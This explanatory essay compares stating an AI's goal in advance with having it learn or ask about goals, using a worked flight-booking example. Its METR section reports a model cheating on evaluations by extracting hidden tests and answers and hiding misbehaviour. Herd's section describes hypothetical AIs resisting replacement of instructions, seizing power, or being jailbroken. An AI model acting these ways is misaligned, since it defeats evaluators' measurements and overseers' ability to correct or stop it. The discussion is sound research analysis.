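# Giving an AI its goals or having it ask its principals what they want

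## Telling an AI its goal, or letting it find out

An AI system that acts for someone needs a goal. The people who build or use it can write the goal down beforehand, as code, a rule or an instruction in ordinary words. Or they can build the system to start out unsure of what they want and learn it from evidence, such as their answers to its questions or the choices they make. The two designs can behave differently even in a task as small as booking a flight.

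Ana tells an assistant to book the cheapest flight. The options are a night flight and a more expensive day flight. If she cares only about the price, the night flight is worth 10 to her and the day flight 4. But she may also care about arriving rested, and have used "cheapest" loosely to mean the cheapest flight that a sensible person would take. In that case the night flight is worth 0 and the day flight 9. Based on its records about travellers, the assistant gives the first reading a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3.

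| | Ana cares only about price (0.7) | Ana cares about arriving rested (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night flight | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Day flight | 4 | 9 | 5.5 |

The last column shows each flight's expected value, which is the sum of its value under each reading times the probability of that reading. For the night flight that is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.0, and for the day flight 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5. An assistant that simply obeys the words and one that maximises expected value both book the night flight. Three times in ten, that ticket is worth nothing to Ana, when she could have had the day flight, worth 9. This happens because both assistants lack a fact about Ana that she could have supplied if asked, not because they misread the sentence or miscalculated.

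### The terms

A principal is a person or body on whose behalf an assistant acts. For now, Ana is her assistant's only principal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on the model, and the users. If a travel agency ran Ana's assistant, the agency would be an operator, with its own views on which tickets to sell.

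"Book the cheapest flight" is a stated goal, an objective that someone gives the system in advance. Its two readings are candidate goals, and the assistant assigns each a probability. The worths in the table are utilities, numbers that measure how good an outcome is under one candidate goal. *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, takes the idea from von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 work, according to which one can describe any rational agent by a function that gives every state of the world a number for its desirability.

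The calculation works only if a 9 for the Ana who wants rest and a 10 for the Ana who wants a bargain are on the same scale. Doubling every utility in the table would leave the assistant's choice unchanged, but doubling only those in the "rested" column, to 0 and 18, would make the day flight win by 8.2 to 7.0. Ana's instruction doesn't establish a common scale, so whoever designs the assistant has to choose one for her.

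The choice also depends on how sure the assistant is. If p is the probability that Ana cares only about price, the night flight scores 10p and the day flight scores 4p + 9(1 − p), so the two are equal at p = 0.6. The assistant's estimate of 0.7 is not far above that, and fairly modest evidence could switch its choice to the day flight.

Finally, the fare is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what Ana wants that can differ from it. A lower fare is usually better for her, but a system that searches hard for the lowest one can cause problems. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) explains why by citing Russell's observation that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. A program that minimises the fare ignores the hour of departure and the number of changes, so it will accept a four o'clock start and two extra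 stops to save a few euros. Soares's own example is a very capable machine told to find a process that clears cancer cells from a human body without harming the person, an instruction that does not rule out kidnapping people as test subjects. He finds the same weakness in a proposal to have machines maximise human happiness as measured from faces and voices.

A clever enough system might understand what Ana meant, but Soares points out that she also needs it to act on that understanding. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. An assistant that maximises savings on the fare could accurately predict that Ana will hate the night flight and still book it. Its designers have to make that prediction affect which flight it books.

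### Where the worry comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the classic warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people who start a machine too fast and irrevocable to interrupt had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a bottle factory set to maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also drew on tales of literal-minded magic, such as *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. Russell adds King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that his food and family turned to gold too. In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), Russell says that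 what people ask for is evidence of what they want and "not ground truth". He says a good robot would have asked Midas whether he was sure and offered him a way to turn chosen objects to gold one at a time.

Wiener's warning applies when people can't step in to correct what the machine does. If Ana can cancel the ticket free of charge within a day, a wrong guess wastes a few minutes of her time. If the fare is non-refundable, or the assistant books while she is asleep and she finds out at the airport, the assistant needs to have the right purpose before it books.

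Developers of present-day assistants do not want the literal reading either. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for a business trip to London, with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf. In the recommended reply, the assistant sends back a short plan before paying for anything. The plan includes a budget limit of $4,000 and the line "I'll assume you prefer non-stop", and it invites corrections, so the user can see what the assistant has guessed. OpenAI also wants the model to assume that users have the preferences of an average, reasonable person, so that it does not bother them with trivial questions. This is a sensible default, but it is also how Ana gets the night flight, because the average traveller in her example wants the lowest fare, and she loses out if she is among the three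 in ten who do not.

### Learning the goal from evidence

Value learning means designing a system to be uncertain about what its principals want and to learn it from evidence. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave the idea an early formal statement. His proposal replaces the single built-in utility function with "a pool of possible utility functions", in the words that LessWrong's *Value learning* quotes from him, and with a probability for each that depends on what the agent has seen and done so far. In its simplest form the rule is to choose the action a with the highest score, where

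score(a) = Σ P(U | E) × U(a)

Here U is one candidate goal, U(a) is how good action a is according to that goal, and P(U | E) is the probability of that goal given the evidence E. The sign Σ means adding up over all the candidates. The AI therefore weighs each candidate goal by its probability before acting.

The expected values in Ana's table come from applying this formula to only her instruction and some general knowledge of travellers. Now suppose that the assistant can read her calendar and finds a presentation at nine on the morning she arrives. Suppose also, using made-up figures, that 70% of travellers who care about rest have such an appointment, compared with 20% of those who care only about price. The assistant multiplies each earlier probability by the chance of finding the appointment under that reading, which gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for price and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for rest. Dividing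 each by their sum, 0.35, gives new probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The night flight now scores 4.0 and the day flight 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.0, so the assistant books the day flight. On her instruction alone, it would have booked the night flight, as would the assistant that obeys the words. That second assistant still books the night flight after reading the calendar, because the appointment doesn't affect which fare is lowest.

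Ana's example gives the assistant some reason to average over the possible goals instead of serving only the likeliest one. A commenter on *Superintelligence 21*, an online reading-group post about the value-learning section of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, claimed that children pick the likeliest goal when they infer what someone else is after, and that averaging produces a hybrid that serves none of the goals well. In Ana's case, with a probability of 0.55 for price, the likeliest goal calls for the night flight, but the expected values are 5.5 for the night flight and 6.25 for the day flight. The day flight has the higher expected value, although it serves the less likely goal, because it guards against the worse mistake.

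Under Dewey's full rule, the agent looks further ahead than under the formula above. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the agent considers every possible future course of events and judges each by the probabilities over goals that it would hold if that future came about. Such an agent has a reason to seek evidence, since better evidence now means better choices later. It may also have a reason to influence which evidence turns up. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when this influence becomes a problem for agents that learn their values, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

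Dewey was arguing against reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much of a reward signal as it can. He objected that people have goals other than maximising reward, so a very capable system of this type would often work against them. *Superintelligence 21* illustrates the difference between this and value learning with an owner who calls certain actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to seek the word itself, tricking the owner into saying it if that works. A value learner treats the word as evidence of something hidden, so tricking the owner into repeating it only makes the evidence less reliable. The same applies to Ana's star ratings. An assistant that maximises stars gains by pestering her for five of them, whereas one that uses stars to learn about her taste in flights gains nothing from a rating she gave under pressure.

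One commenter in that discussion disputed the contrast, arguing that a system trained on the owner's shouts could instead conclude that its goal is to cause the shout, since that conclusion fits the training examples equally well. The reply was that this depends on how the system models the cause of the word. If the system treats the word as an effect of the action being good, forcing someone to say it doesn't make the action good. That seems right, but the designers still have to make sure the system ends up with that model.

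Another participant asked why we should expect the pool of candidates to contain an adequate goal at all. Suppose that Ana wants to travel with a colleague who is on the day flight. If the assistant's only candidate goals are "price" and "rest", it has given this wish a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. It may still book the right flight by luck, but it will have learned the wrong goal and may choose the wrong flight on the next trip, when the colleague travels at night.

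### Four sources of evidence

In Dewey's scheme, the designers must specify what counts as evidence about the goal. Much of the disagreement over how an AI system should get its goals is about what should count, and four answers have serious support.

An AI's designers or principals can state its goal in advance, and the system pursues what they wrote. The system can instead interview its principals, choosing each question based on their earlier answers. It can infer what they want from their behaviour, as in Russell's principles for beneficial machines. Or it can try to work out their idealised preferences, which are what they would want with more knowledge, more time and better reasoning, and act on those.

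The answers also differ in who or what determines the final choice. If only the stated goal counts, Ana's instruction determines it, and she gets the cheapest ticket until she changes the instruction. An assistant that asks lets Ana decide, at least on the questions it asks. An assistant that goes by behaviour may book a day flight because she paid extra for one on each of her last five trips, even though she typed "cheapest". Its inference then overrides her instruction, unless the designers have given her a way to cancel. If idealised preferences count, the choice depends on what a better-informed Ana would say. Since that Ana does not exist, the decision in practice falls to whoever, or whatever, estimates her answer.

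Working systems mix these methods. Askell and colleagues have written a long stated goal for Claude, in which they want it to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", infer standards that a user might not mention even if asked, request clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and encourage only the reliance on itself that the person would endorse on reflection. Mixing does no harm as long as the sources agree. But suppose Ana types "cheapest", has a record of buying day flights, answers "I don't mind" when the assistant asks, and would choose the night flight if she knew how well she sleeps on planes. The assistant then has to rank its sources. Averaging over candidate goals won't produce that ranking, because the assistant's starting probabilities already include a judgment about how far to trust each source.

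## The case for stating the goal in advance

If only the stated goal counts, nobody has to rank the sources. The assistant follows Ana's instruction and ignores her old bookings and whatever a wiser Ana would say. This looks crude compared with the alternatives. Its advantages come mostly from having someone write the goal down before the system acts on it.

When a goal is stated in advance, people can read it and object while it is still easy to change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls for "a clear public framework" for the behaviour of AI systems and says that more people should be able to understand and help shape them. One outside response, the blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, works through an earlier revision of the spec in detail and finds three specifications in it: a five-level chain of command, a set of rules for safety and another for performance.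 Such an analysis would be much harder if the goal were a set of probabilities inside a trained model.

A written goal also gives testers a standard to test against. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec. A tester who has the text can write a case, decide beforehand what the right response is, and count how often the model gives it. If the system infers its goal, the tester first has to find out what the person really wanted, which is the thing in dispute.

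The travel agency that runs Ana's assistant can also enforce a written rule, for instance by blocking any ticket above her spending limit, whatever the assistant believes about her. Stating the goal makes it clear who is responsible for the result. If Ana typed "cheapest" and got the cheapest ticket, she knows what to change next time. If the assistant bought a more expensive one because it inferred she would like it, the blame is split among the engineers who chose its starting probabilities, the data about other travellers, and perhaps Ana's own past bookings.

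A stated goal can also be more sophisticated than "cheapest". Suppose the agency writes one rule for all its customers and, as in Ana's table, seven in ten care only about price and three in ten about arriving rested. As before, 20% of the first group and 70% of the second have an appointment on the morning they arrive.

| Written rule | Average worth to customers who care only about price (0.7) | Average worth to customers who care about rest (0.3) | Expected value |
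|---|---|---|---|
| Always book the cheapest flight | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Never book a night flight | 4 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Book the cheapest, but a day flight before a morning appointment | 8.8 | 6.3 | 8.05 |

The ban on night flights helps the three in ten customers who want rest, but the others lose more than those customers gain. The rule about appointments does better than either banning night flights or always booking them. Among customers who care only about price, one in five gets the day flight (worth 4) and the rest get the night flight (worth 10), an average of 8.8. Among those who want rest, 70% get a flight worth 9 and the others get nothing, an average of 6.3. The overall average of 8.05 is exactly what an assistant would achieve by reading calendars and updating its probabilities, because it would make the same bookings. The agency has done the inference once, in advance, and written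 the result as a rule that any customer can read and dispute.

A stated goal is limited by the foresight of whoever writes it. Somebody at the agency had to think of the appointment, and nobody thought of the customer whose colleague is on the day flight, so no rule covers her. The best-known attempt to write a goal for a very capable machine failed because its writers lacked that foresight.

### Hibbard's proposal

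In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that machines far more intelligent than people should have human happiness as their goal. As Soares describes the plan, engineers would first train a fairly simple system to recognise positive emotions from facial expressions, tone of voice and body language. They would then build a more intelligent system that takes the actions it predicts will lead to many such emotions. Although a machine learns what happiness looks like, people still state the goal in advance, and nothing the finished machine learns about their wishes can change it.

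The proposal had considerable strengths. Most people want happiness for those they love, and a machine can measure its outward signs. Hibbard also specified that the machine should serve the happiness of all humans, ahead of narrow interests such as corporate profit or military power. He worried more about AI that would serve a wealthy few than about a technical accident. Stating the goal publicly in advance is one way to settle whom the machine serves before anyone can change the goal for their own benefit.

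Soares argues that such a machine would fill the world with cheap animatronic dolls. Its recogniser responds only to faces, voices and posture, not to happiness itself, so the machine's score is the number of human-shaped objects that appear to show positive emotion.

Soares then imagines each outcome the machine could cause as a point in a space with three axes: the number of these objects, their average size, and their average moral worth. Almost all human experience lies in one small region of that space, where the things that smile are people about two metres tall. Within that region, counting smiles is a decent way to count happy people. But the score doesn't measure size or moral worth, so the machine takes them into account only as ways to raise the count.

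Making small objects is a very effective way to raise the score. Seventy kilograms of material makes one adult human or ten thousand seven-gram dolls, and each doll scores as much as the adult. The smallest things that can imitate a smile have little or no moral worth. The highest scores therefore come from outcomes that no human being has ever lived in and that nobody would want the machine to produce.

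Soares compares this to linear programming, a method for finding the largest value of a quantity subject to linear limits. The maximum in such a problem is provably at a corner of the permitted region, or sometimes along a whole edge, including its corners. The world is not a linear program, and Soares claims only that something similar holds "for intuitively similar reasons". That is enough to explain why a modest improvement and an extreme one can look so different. A system that raises the count slightly might tell jokes, but one that searches the whole region for the maximum ends up in a corner.

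Hibbard at first rejected this criticism, replying in 2006 that by the time anyone could build such a machine, they could also build recognisers more accurate than any human, which tiny pictures of smiling faces would certainly not fool. This is a fair reply to the crudest version of the objection, but accuracy on existing faces is little evidence of accuracy on objects that a powerful system might design to pass the test. Soares makes a related point that someone could collect training examples of happy people and of people suffering, label them all correctly, and never think to include a mechanical doll labelled as worthless, because its worthlessness seems too obvious to mention. He repeats a well-known parable about a program trained to find tanks hidden among trees. It did well on the test photographs but failed on new ones, because the pictures with tanks came from a cloudy day and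 the program had learned to judge brightness.

Another natural response is to patch the goal. If the machine would build dolls, the designers could require that the emotions come from real humans, but it might then drug those humans. If the designers forbid drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. According to Soares, each patch blocks one route to a higher count, but the system still maximises the count, so it takes the nearest route left.

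The same thing can happen to Ana on a small scale. Suppose the night flight costs €150 and the day flight €240. If she forbids departures between midnight and six, the assistant finds a €165 ticket with an eleven-hour wait between planes. If she then forbids long waits, it finds a €180 ticket from an airport two hours away. It will choose the day flight only after she has ruled out every worse flight that costs less. She can eventually do that with forty flights on sale, and she could always read the list herself, but there is no list of all the ways a very intelligent machine could produce the appearance of a smile.

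Even very simple optimisers can find options that their designers overlooked. Soares cites a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, had to develop an oscillating circuit. It used the printed tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. It would have produced an ordinary oscillator if it had worked on an abstract model of the board containing everything that people thought relevant. Soares finds the same problem in Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal to make machines curious and creative by rewarding them for discovering regularities in data. A machine could score far better by generating encrypted data and then revealing the key to itself.

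Soares reports that Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw, and cites a 2012 work by Hibbard. By then Hibbard held that any summary of human values a person could write down would be inaccurate, and he wanted machines to learn the values instead.

The argument defeats Hibbard's original design but not every stated goal, because it assumes a system that searches hard for a maximum and has enough freedom to reach strange outcomes. Soares mentions systems that would not push so hard in any direction as a promising line of research, but leaves them aside. An assistant that compares forty flights and can't spend more than €300 might serve Ana badly, but its options are far from the extreme outcomes that worry him.

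### Goals in plain language

Developers today mostly state goals in ordinary sentences. The user types a request, and the developer has already written a long document on how the model should treat requests, including whose instructions prevail when they conflict.

OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* divides it into objectives, rules and default behaviours, and one default is "Assume best intentions from the user or developer". OpenAI has revised the document many times since. Its *Model Release Notes* record an update on 18 August 2026 that clarified how assistants should handle false premises and added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A revision from September 2025 matters more for Ana. OpenAI's models had by then begun to take actions as well as answer questions, and the company added principles for this. The assistant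 may act only within a scope that the user has accepted, explicitly or by implication, and this scope covers costs as well as actions. It should also prefer reversible steps. Under these principles, an assistant needs clearer consent to buy a non-refundable ticket than to buy one Ana can cancel.

OpenAI says that when instructions conflict, the model should give priority to the "letter and spirit" of those with higher authority. OpenAI (2025) also gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which of its actions are "sensitive to assumptions" about what the user wants, and ask first where that would help. Sorting the files into folders does little harm if the assistant has guessed wrong, but deleting them could be a disaster. By the same test, Ana's assistant can search for flights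 on a guess but should consider asking before it pays for one.

Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend et al.) describes it as an 84-page document, written mainly for Claude, that discusses the reasons for the values Anthropic wants it to follow. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the constitution directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank the model's responses. The constitution includes advice to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally.

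The new text replaced one from May 2023. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as a move away from training the model on a simple list of rules. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), one reason for the change was that Claude struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. Anthropic had the same problem as the travel agency, because rules don't cover situations that their writers didn't foresee. Explaining the reasons behind a rule helps a model extend it to those situations.

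When a model has to interpret what its principals want, its behavior is harder to test. Anyone can check whether a model has helped to make a biological weapon, which the constitution forbids as one of a few hard constraints, but two careful testers could disagree about whether it read a request too liberally.

Plain-language goals also bring back some of the guesswork that stated goals were meant to avoid. A model that follows the spirit of an instruction has to estimate what the author meant. This is narrower than estimating everything the person wants, and the text limits the possible answers, but it is still a guess about a person. A model that makes such guesses is close to treating the instruction itself as one more piece of evidence about the goal.

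### Herd's case for AI that follows instructions

The case for plain-language goals rests on how well language models understand ordinary words. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing and pick up much of what people leave unsaid. If someone asks a current model for a way to clear cancer cells from a patient's body, nobody needs to add that the plan can't involve kidnapping test subjects. When Hibbard wrote, it was unclear whether anyone could convey a notion like "harm" to a machine. That worry has shrunk a great deal, though whether a machine will act on what it understands is a separate question.

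Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, makes the fullest case based on this progress. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that can think about any subject and pursue goals. He expects its first developers to make following instructions its central goal, in a form he calls "do what I mean and check". The system would learn what people tend to mean by what they say, which is a smaller task than learning what they want.

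He models the assistant on a good employee. When she is first asked for a report, she repeats back what she will prepare, where the figures will come from and when it will be ready. If she is told to raise sales of one product, she doesn't do it by ruining sales of another. Even if she is certain that her boss longs for a holiday, she asks before clearing his diary for a month. Similarly, if the assistant were confident that Ana would be happier on the day flight, it would tell her so, but it would book the night flight if she repeated that she wanted the cheapest.

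Herd thinks this is easier than giving a machine good values, partly because nobody has to solve ethics first. An obedient system can be halted, since "stop" is an instruction like any other. Its developers can also tell it to be honest about its plans, then use its answers to correct it and improve its obedience. He estimates that language models already understand what people mean more than 90% of the time, and suggests that this might be adequate if the people in charge ask a lot of questions and are willing to shut the system down and rebuild it. Because this process takes time, he concedes that the scheme might be hopeless if machines went very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

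Two essays on AI motivation give further reasons for optimism. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that even small flaws in a system's values are a problem if it pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can, but that following instructions safely leaves much more room for error. Soares's argument is about the first kind of system, so building the second avoids it. *Giving AIs safe motivations* adds that the worst behaviour, such as sabotage or trying to take over the world, would plainly contradict most reasonable instructions. Ana doesn't have to describe a good life to rule out an assistant that steals her money. That essay is most confident of this when it assumes developers have already built a system that follows instructions, and building one is much of the difficulty.

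Maximising obedience can produce extreme behaviour that nobody intended, as maximising other scores can. Herd points out that a system that maximised instruction-following might kill its owner after the first order so that nobody could interrupt it, or seize power to be ready for any future order.

In a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd judges the approach harder than he first thought and also more likely to be tried. A system devoted to its latest instruction has a reason to stop anyone from replacing that instruction, since it would then go unfinished. He suggests a ranked list of standing orders: first shut down if told to, then stay open to new instructions, then carry out the latest one. He admits that this feels like "a clumsy hack". He also worries about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, because a system trained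 mainly to obey may obey anyone who finds the right words. Even without jailbreaks, an obedient system would act no more wisely or kindly than its owner.

The last problem he raises is that developers train models to predict text, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems as well as to follow instructions, and these aims can conflict. A model strongly rewarded for correct answers may pursue them in ways its instructions forbid. By June 2026 there was some evidence of this.

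### Cheating on METR's tests

METR, which evaluates AI models' abilities, sets them software tasks and estimates their "50% time horizon". This is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. METR's set has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. On 26 June, METR (2026) published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI began offering to ChatGPT subscribers in July as its flagship model for complex work.

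METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software set-up. METR defines cheating as any attempt to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the model's ability depends almost entirely on how evaluators treat these runs.

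| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them robust, and judges from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Buntz (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI acknowledges instances of cheating in its own report on the model. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

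Two proxies failed here, and the second depended on the first. Passing the hidden tests was supposed to show that the model had written working software, but the model passed some of them by getting at the tests or the answers. The time horizon was supposed to measure what the model could do, but once enough passes were suspect, METR could no longer say what the number measured. This is the problem Soares describes, though it arose without a superintelligence. The score left out how the model arrived at its answer, which the designers cared about, and the model found an easier way to score. If developers trained an assistant on the share of tickets it bought below a target price, it might likewise book Ana's ticket with a corporate discount code she has no right to use.

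It is harder to judge plain instructions from these results. Some of what METR counts as cheating used strategies that the task disallowed, and it is hard to believe the model thought the task's designers wanted it to extract a hidden answer. METR also lists concealing misbehaviour among the model's undesirable tendencies, and a system that hides what it has done has, in some sense, registered that people would object. This is evidence against the view that understanding the words is enough. It fits Herd's worry that training for correct answers competes with training for obedience, although METR did not trace the cheating to a cause.

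But METR's definition also covers exploiting bugs that the instructions may not have mentioned, and its three estimates do not separate these cases from broken rules. The estimates also don't measure how the model behaves on a task with no hidden test, such as booking a flight. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If so, better instructions might prevent some of the cheating, which would support Herd's case. To find out how much, someone would have to give the same model the same tasks with and without an explicit ban on looking for the answers, and count the violations.

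Such an experiment is possible only because a ban is a stated goal that a tester can check. METR could classify runs as cheating because it had a description of what the tasks allowed. Enforcement still depends on detecting violations. METR took some comfort in OpenAI's monitoring having caught the model's fairly overt misbehaviour, but warned that if a future model appeared to misbehave much less, it might have learned to evade detection.

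## The case for asking the principal

The travel agency's rules sort customers into types, however carefully it writes them, and Ana already knows which type she is. Before paying, the assistant could ask her whether she wants only the lowest fare or needs to arrive rested. People who favour this approach want an AI system to get most of its goal from answers to such questions, and to keep asking as new decisions come up.

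Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, set out the approach for systems far more capable than a booking assistant. They start from the premise that human values, in the sense of everything people prefer in full detail rather than broad aims such as happiness or loyalty, are too complex to describe with simple rules. People therefore answer many questions about what they want, a machine-learning model learns to predict the answers, and developers optimise the AI system to do well according to that model.

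Part of the complexity comes from facts. A rule that mentions gender works only as well as the system recognises gender, and Irving and Askell cite Buolamwini and Gebru, who found that several commercial classifiers with a 1% error rate on white men failed on black women up to 34% of the time. Values also differ between cultures, legal systems and situations. And people often know what they think of a case without being able to state the rule behind it. Ana might struggle to write down how many euros an hour of sleep is worth, and how that changes before a presentation. But if the assistant shows her a €150 night flight and a €240 day flight, she can pick one. Irving and Askell hope that a model trained on enough of these judgements would have the same "fuzzy access to approximate rules" that people have.

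Judging cases also takes less foresight than writing rules. In Soares's account of Hibbard's plan, nobody labels a mechanical doll as worthless, because nobody thinks of it. Irving and Askell would also train the system to propose actions, and the questions would change as it learned to do new things. A system that came up with the dolls would have to show them to a person, who would say no. This protection lasts only while people are asked about the system's new proposals. If the developers stop asking and let the system maximise the learned model's score, that score is a proxy like the one from Hibbard's recogniser.

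The method had worked in simple cases by 2019, including Atari games and easy robotics tasks. Its main practical limit was getting enough answers, since people are slow and expensive compared with computers. Irving and Askell therefore proposed letting the system learn how the world works from books and the internet, and using people's answers to teach it which of the patterns it finds are good.

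### When the answers run out

People will leave some questions unanswered and disagree about others. Irving and Askell count a system as aligned if it recognises what it does not know and chooses actions that work out acceptably either way. They admit this is not always possible. For example, a driver whose brakes have failed must swerve left or right at once. But they believe that doing nothing is usually a safe fallback. The system can wait, gather more answers, or hand the decision back to people. Doing nothing may not be the best choice, but it leaves people roughly where they would have been without a powerful AI system.

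That reasoning suits a machine considering something drastic and irreversible, when a delay would do much less harm than a mistake. It is weaker once people rely on the system. If both of Ana's flights sell out while the assistant waits for a reply, she is worse off than she would have been without an assistant, because she would have booked a ticket herself.

### An interview as an algorithm

An interview can be written as a short procedure. The assistant holds a set of candidate goals, each with a probability. For every question it could ask, it works out how good its choice would be on average once it had the answer. It asks the question that would improve the choice most, updates its probabilities on the reply, and repeats until no remaining question is worth its cost. The expected improvement, before subtracting the cost, is the value of the question:

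value of a question = Σ P(answer) × (best expected value after that answer) − (best expected value now)

The sum runs over the possible answers. Decision theorists have used this measure since the 1960s, and *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to assistants built on language models. In one of the paper's test tasks, the assistant chooses one of three flights for a traveller, given five of the traveller's earlier choices.

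If Ana's assistant doesn't ask, it books the night flight, which has an expected value of 7.0. Now suppose it asks what she cares about and her answer is always right. Seven times in ten she says "price", and it books the night flight, worth 10. Three times in ten she says "rest", and it books the day flight, worth 9. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7, so asking is worth 9.7 − 7.0 = 2.7. The whole gain comes from the three cases in ten where her answer changes the booking and she gets a flight worth 9 instead of one worth 0.

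Her answer may be wrong, though, because she is in a hurry or misunderstands the question. Suppose it is right four times in five, whichever kind of traveller she is.

| What Ana wants | What she answers | Probability | Flight booked | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | Price | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | Night | 10 |
| Low price | Rest | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | Day | 4 |
| Rest | Rest | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | Day | 9 |
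| Rest | Price | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | Night | 0 |

Multiplying each probability by the worth beside it and adding the results gives 5.6 + 0.56 + 2.16 + 0 = 8.32. The question is now worth 1.32, about half as much as before. If her answers were right less than about 61% of the time, asking would be worth nothing, because the assistant would book the night flight whatever she said. Even after hearing "rest", it would think it more than 60% likely that she cared only about price.

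The assistant should ask if the value of the question is greater than the burden of answering it, measured on the same scale as the flights. Suppose reading and answering a message is a burden of 0.5 for Ana. If four in five of her answers are right, the question is worth 1.32, so the assistant should ask. Whether it should then check with a second, differently worded question of the same reliability depends on her answer. If she said "price", a second question is worth nothing, because even a contrary answer would only return the probability of price to its starting value of 0.7, and the assistant would still choose the night flight. If she said "rest", the probability of price has dropped to 0.37 and a second question is worth 0.63, which is still more than 0.5, so the assistant asks again.

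Asking the principal is less valuable when the AI can gather evidence without troubling her. Reading her calendar for morning appointments raised the expected value from 7.0 to 8.05, so a perfectly reliable answer is then worth 1.65 on average instead of 2.7.

Sometimes it is better to act first and let the person object. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that compares asking with acting immediately, and counts what it would learn from a correction as part of the value of acting. Suppose Ana can cancel for free, always checks her tickets, and loses time worth 1 when she needs one changed. Booking the night flight immediately is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (9 − 1) = 9.4. Asking first, even with a perfectly reliable answer, is worth 9.7 − 0.5 = 9.2, because a question would take up her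 time on every trip, while she would need to correct a booking on only three trips in ten. If the fare is non-refundable, booking immediately is worth only 7.0 again, and the assistant should ask.

Many systems instead ask the question they expect to reduce their uncertainty most, a measure called expected information gain. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that this measure ignores whether the information matters for the task. Suppose Ana is equally likely to prefer a window or an aisle seat, and both flights offer both. Asking about seats removes one bit of uncertainty, while asking about price and rest removes only 0.88 of a bit, because the assistant already leans towards price. But her seat preference can't affect which flight the assistant should book, so asking about it is worth nothing for this decision. Dong and colleagues argue that the stakes matter too. If questions are equally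 burdensome in both cases, an assistant should ask more of them before naming a patient's disease than before guessing an animal in a game.

### Preference elicitation

Decision theorists had worked out most of this long before assistants ran on language models. They call the task preference elicitation, and by 1997 there was research on an automated travel assistant. The best early example is *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000), which studied women deciding whether to have a prenatal test for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. Both tests increased the risk of miscarriage. The more accurate one could be done earlier but increased the risk more.

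The right choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about the possible outcomes. But clinicians often used a single set of utilities for all patients, and so advised every woman over 35 to be tested. Like the travel agency's rules, that advice took no account of what the individual wanted.

The standard way to measure a person's utilities was to ask her about a series of imaginary gambles. The interviewer asked whether she would prefer a given outcome for sure or a gamble that gave the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst one otherwise. Her utility for the sure outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, was the p at which she had no preference. Finding it took several questions, and her answers were least reliable close to that point. The model had 108 outcomes, so a full interview would have been exhausting.

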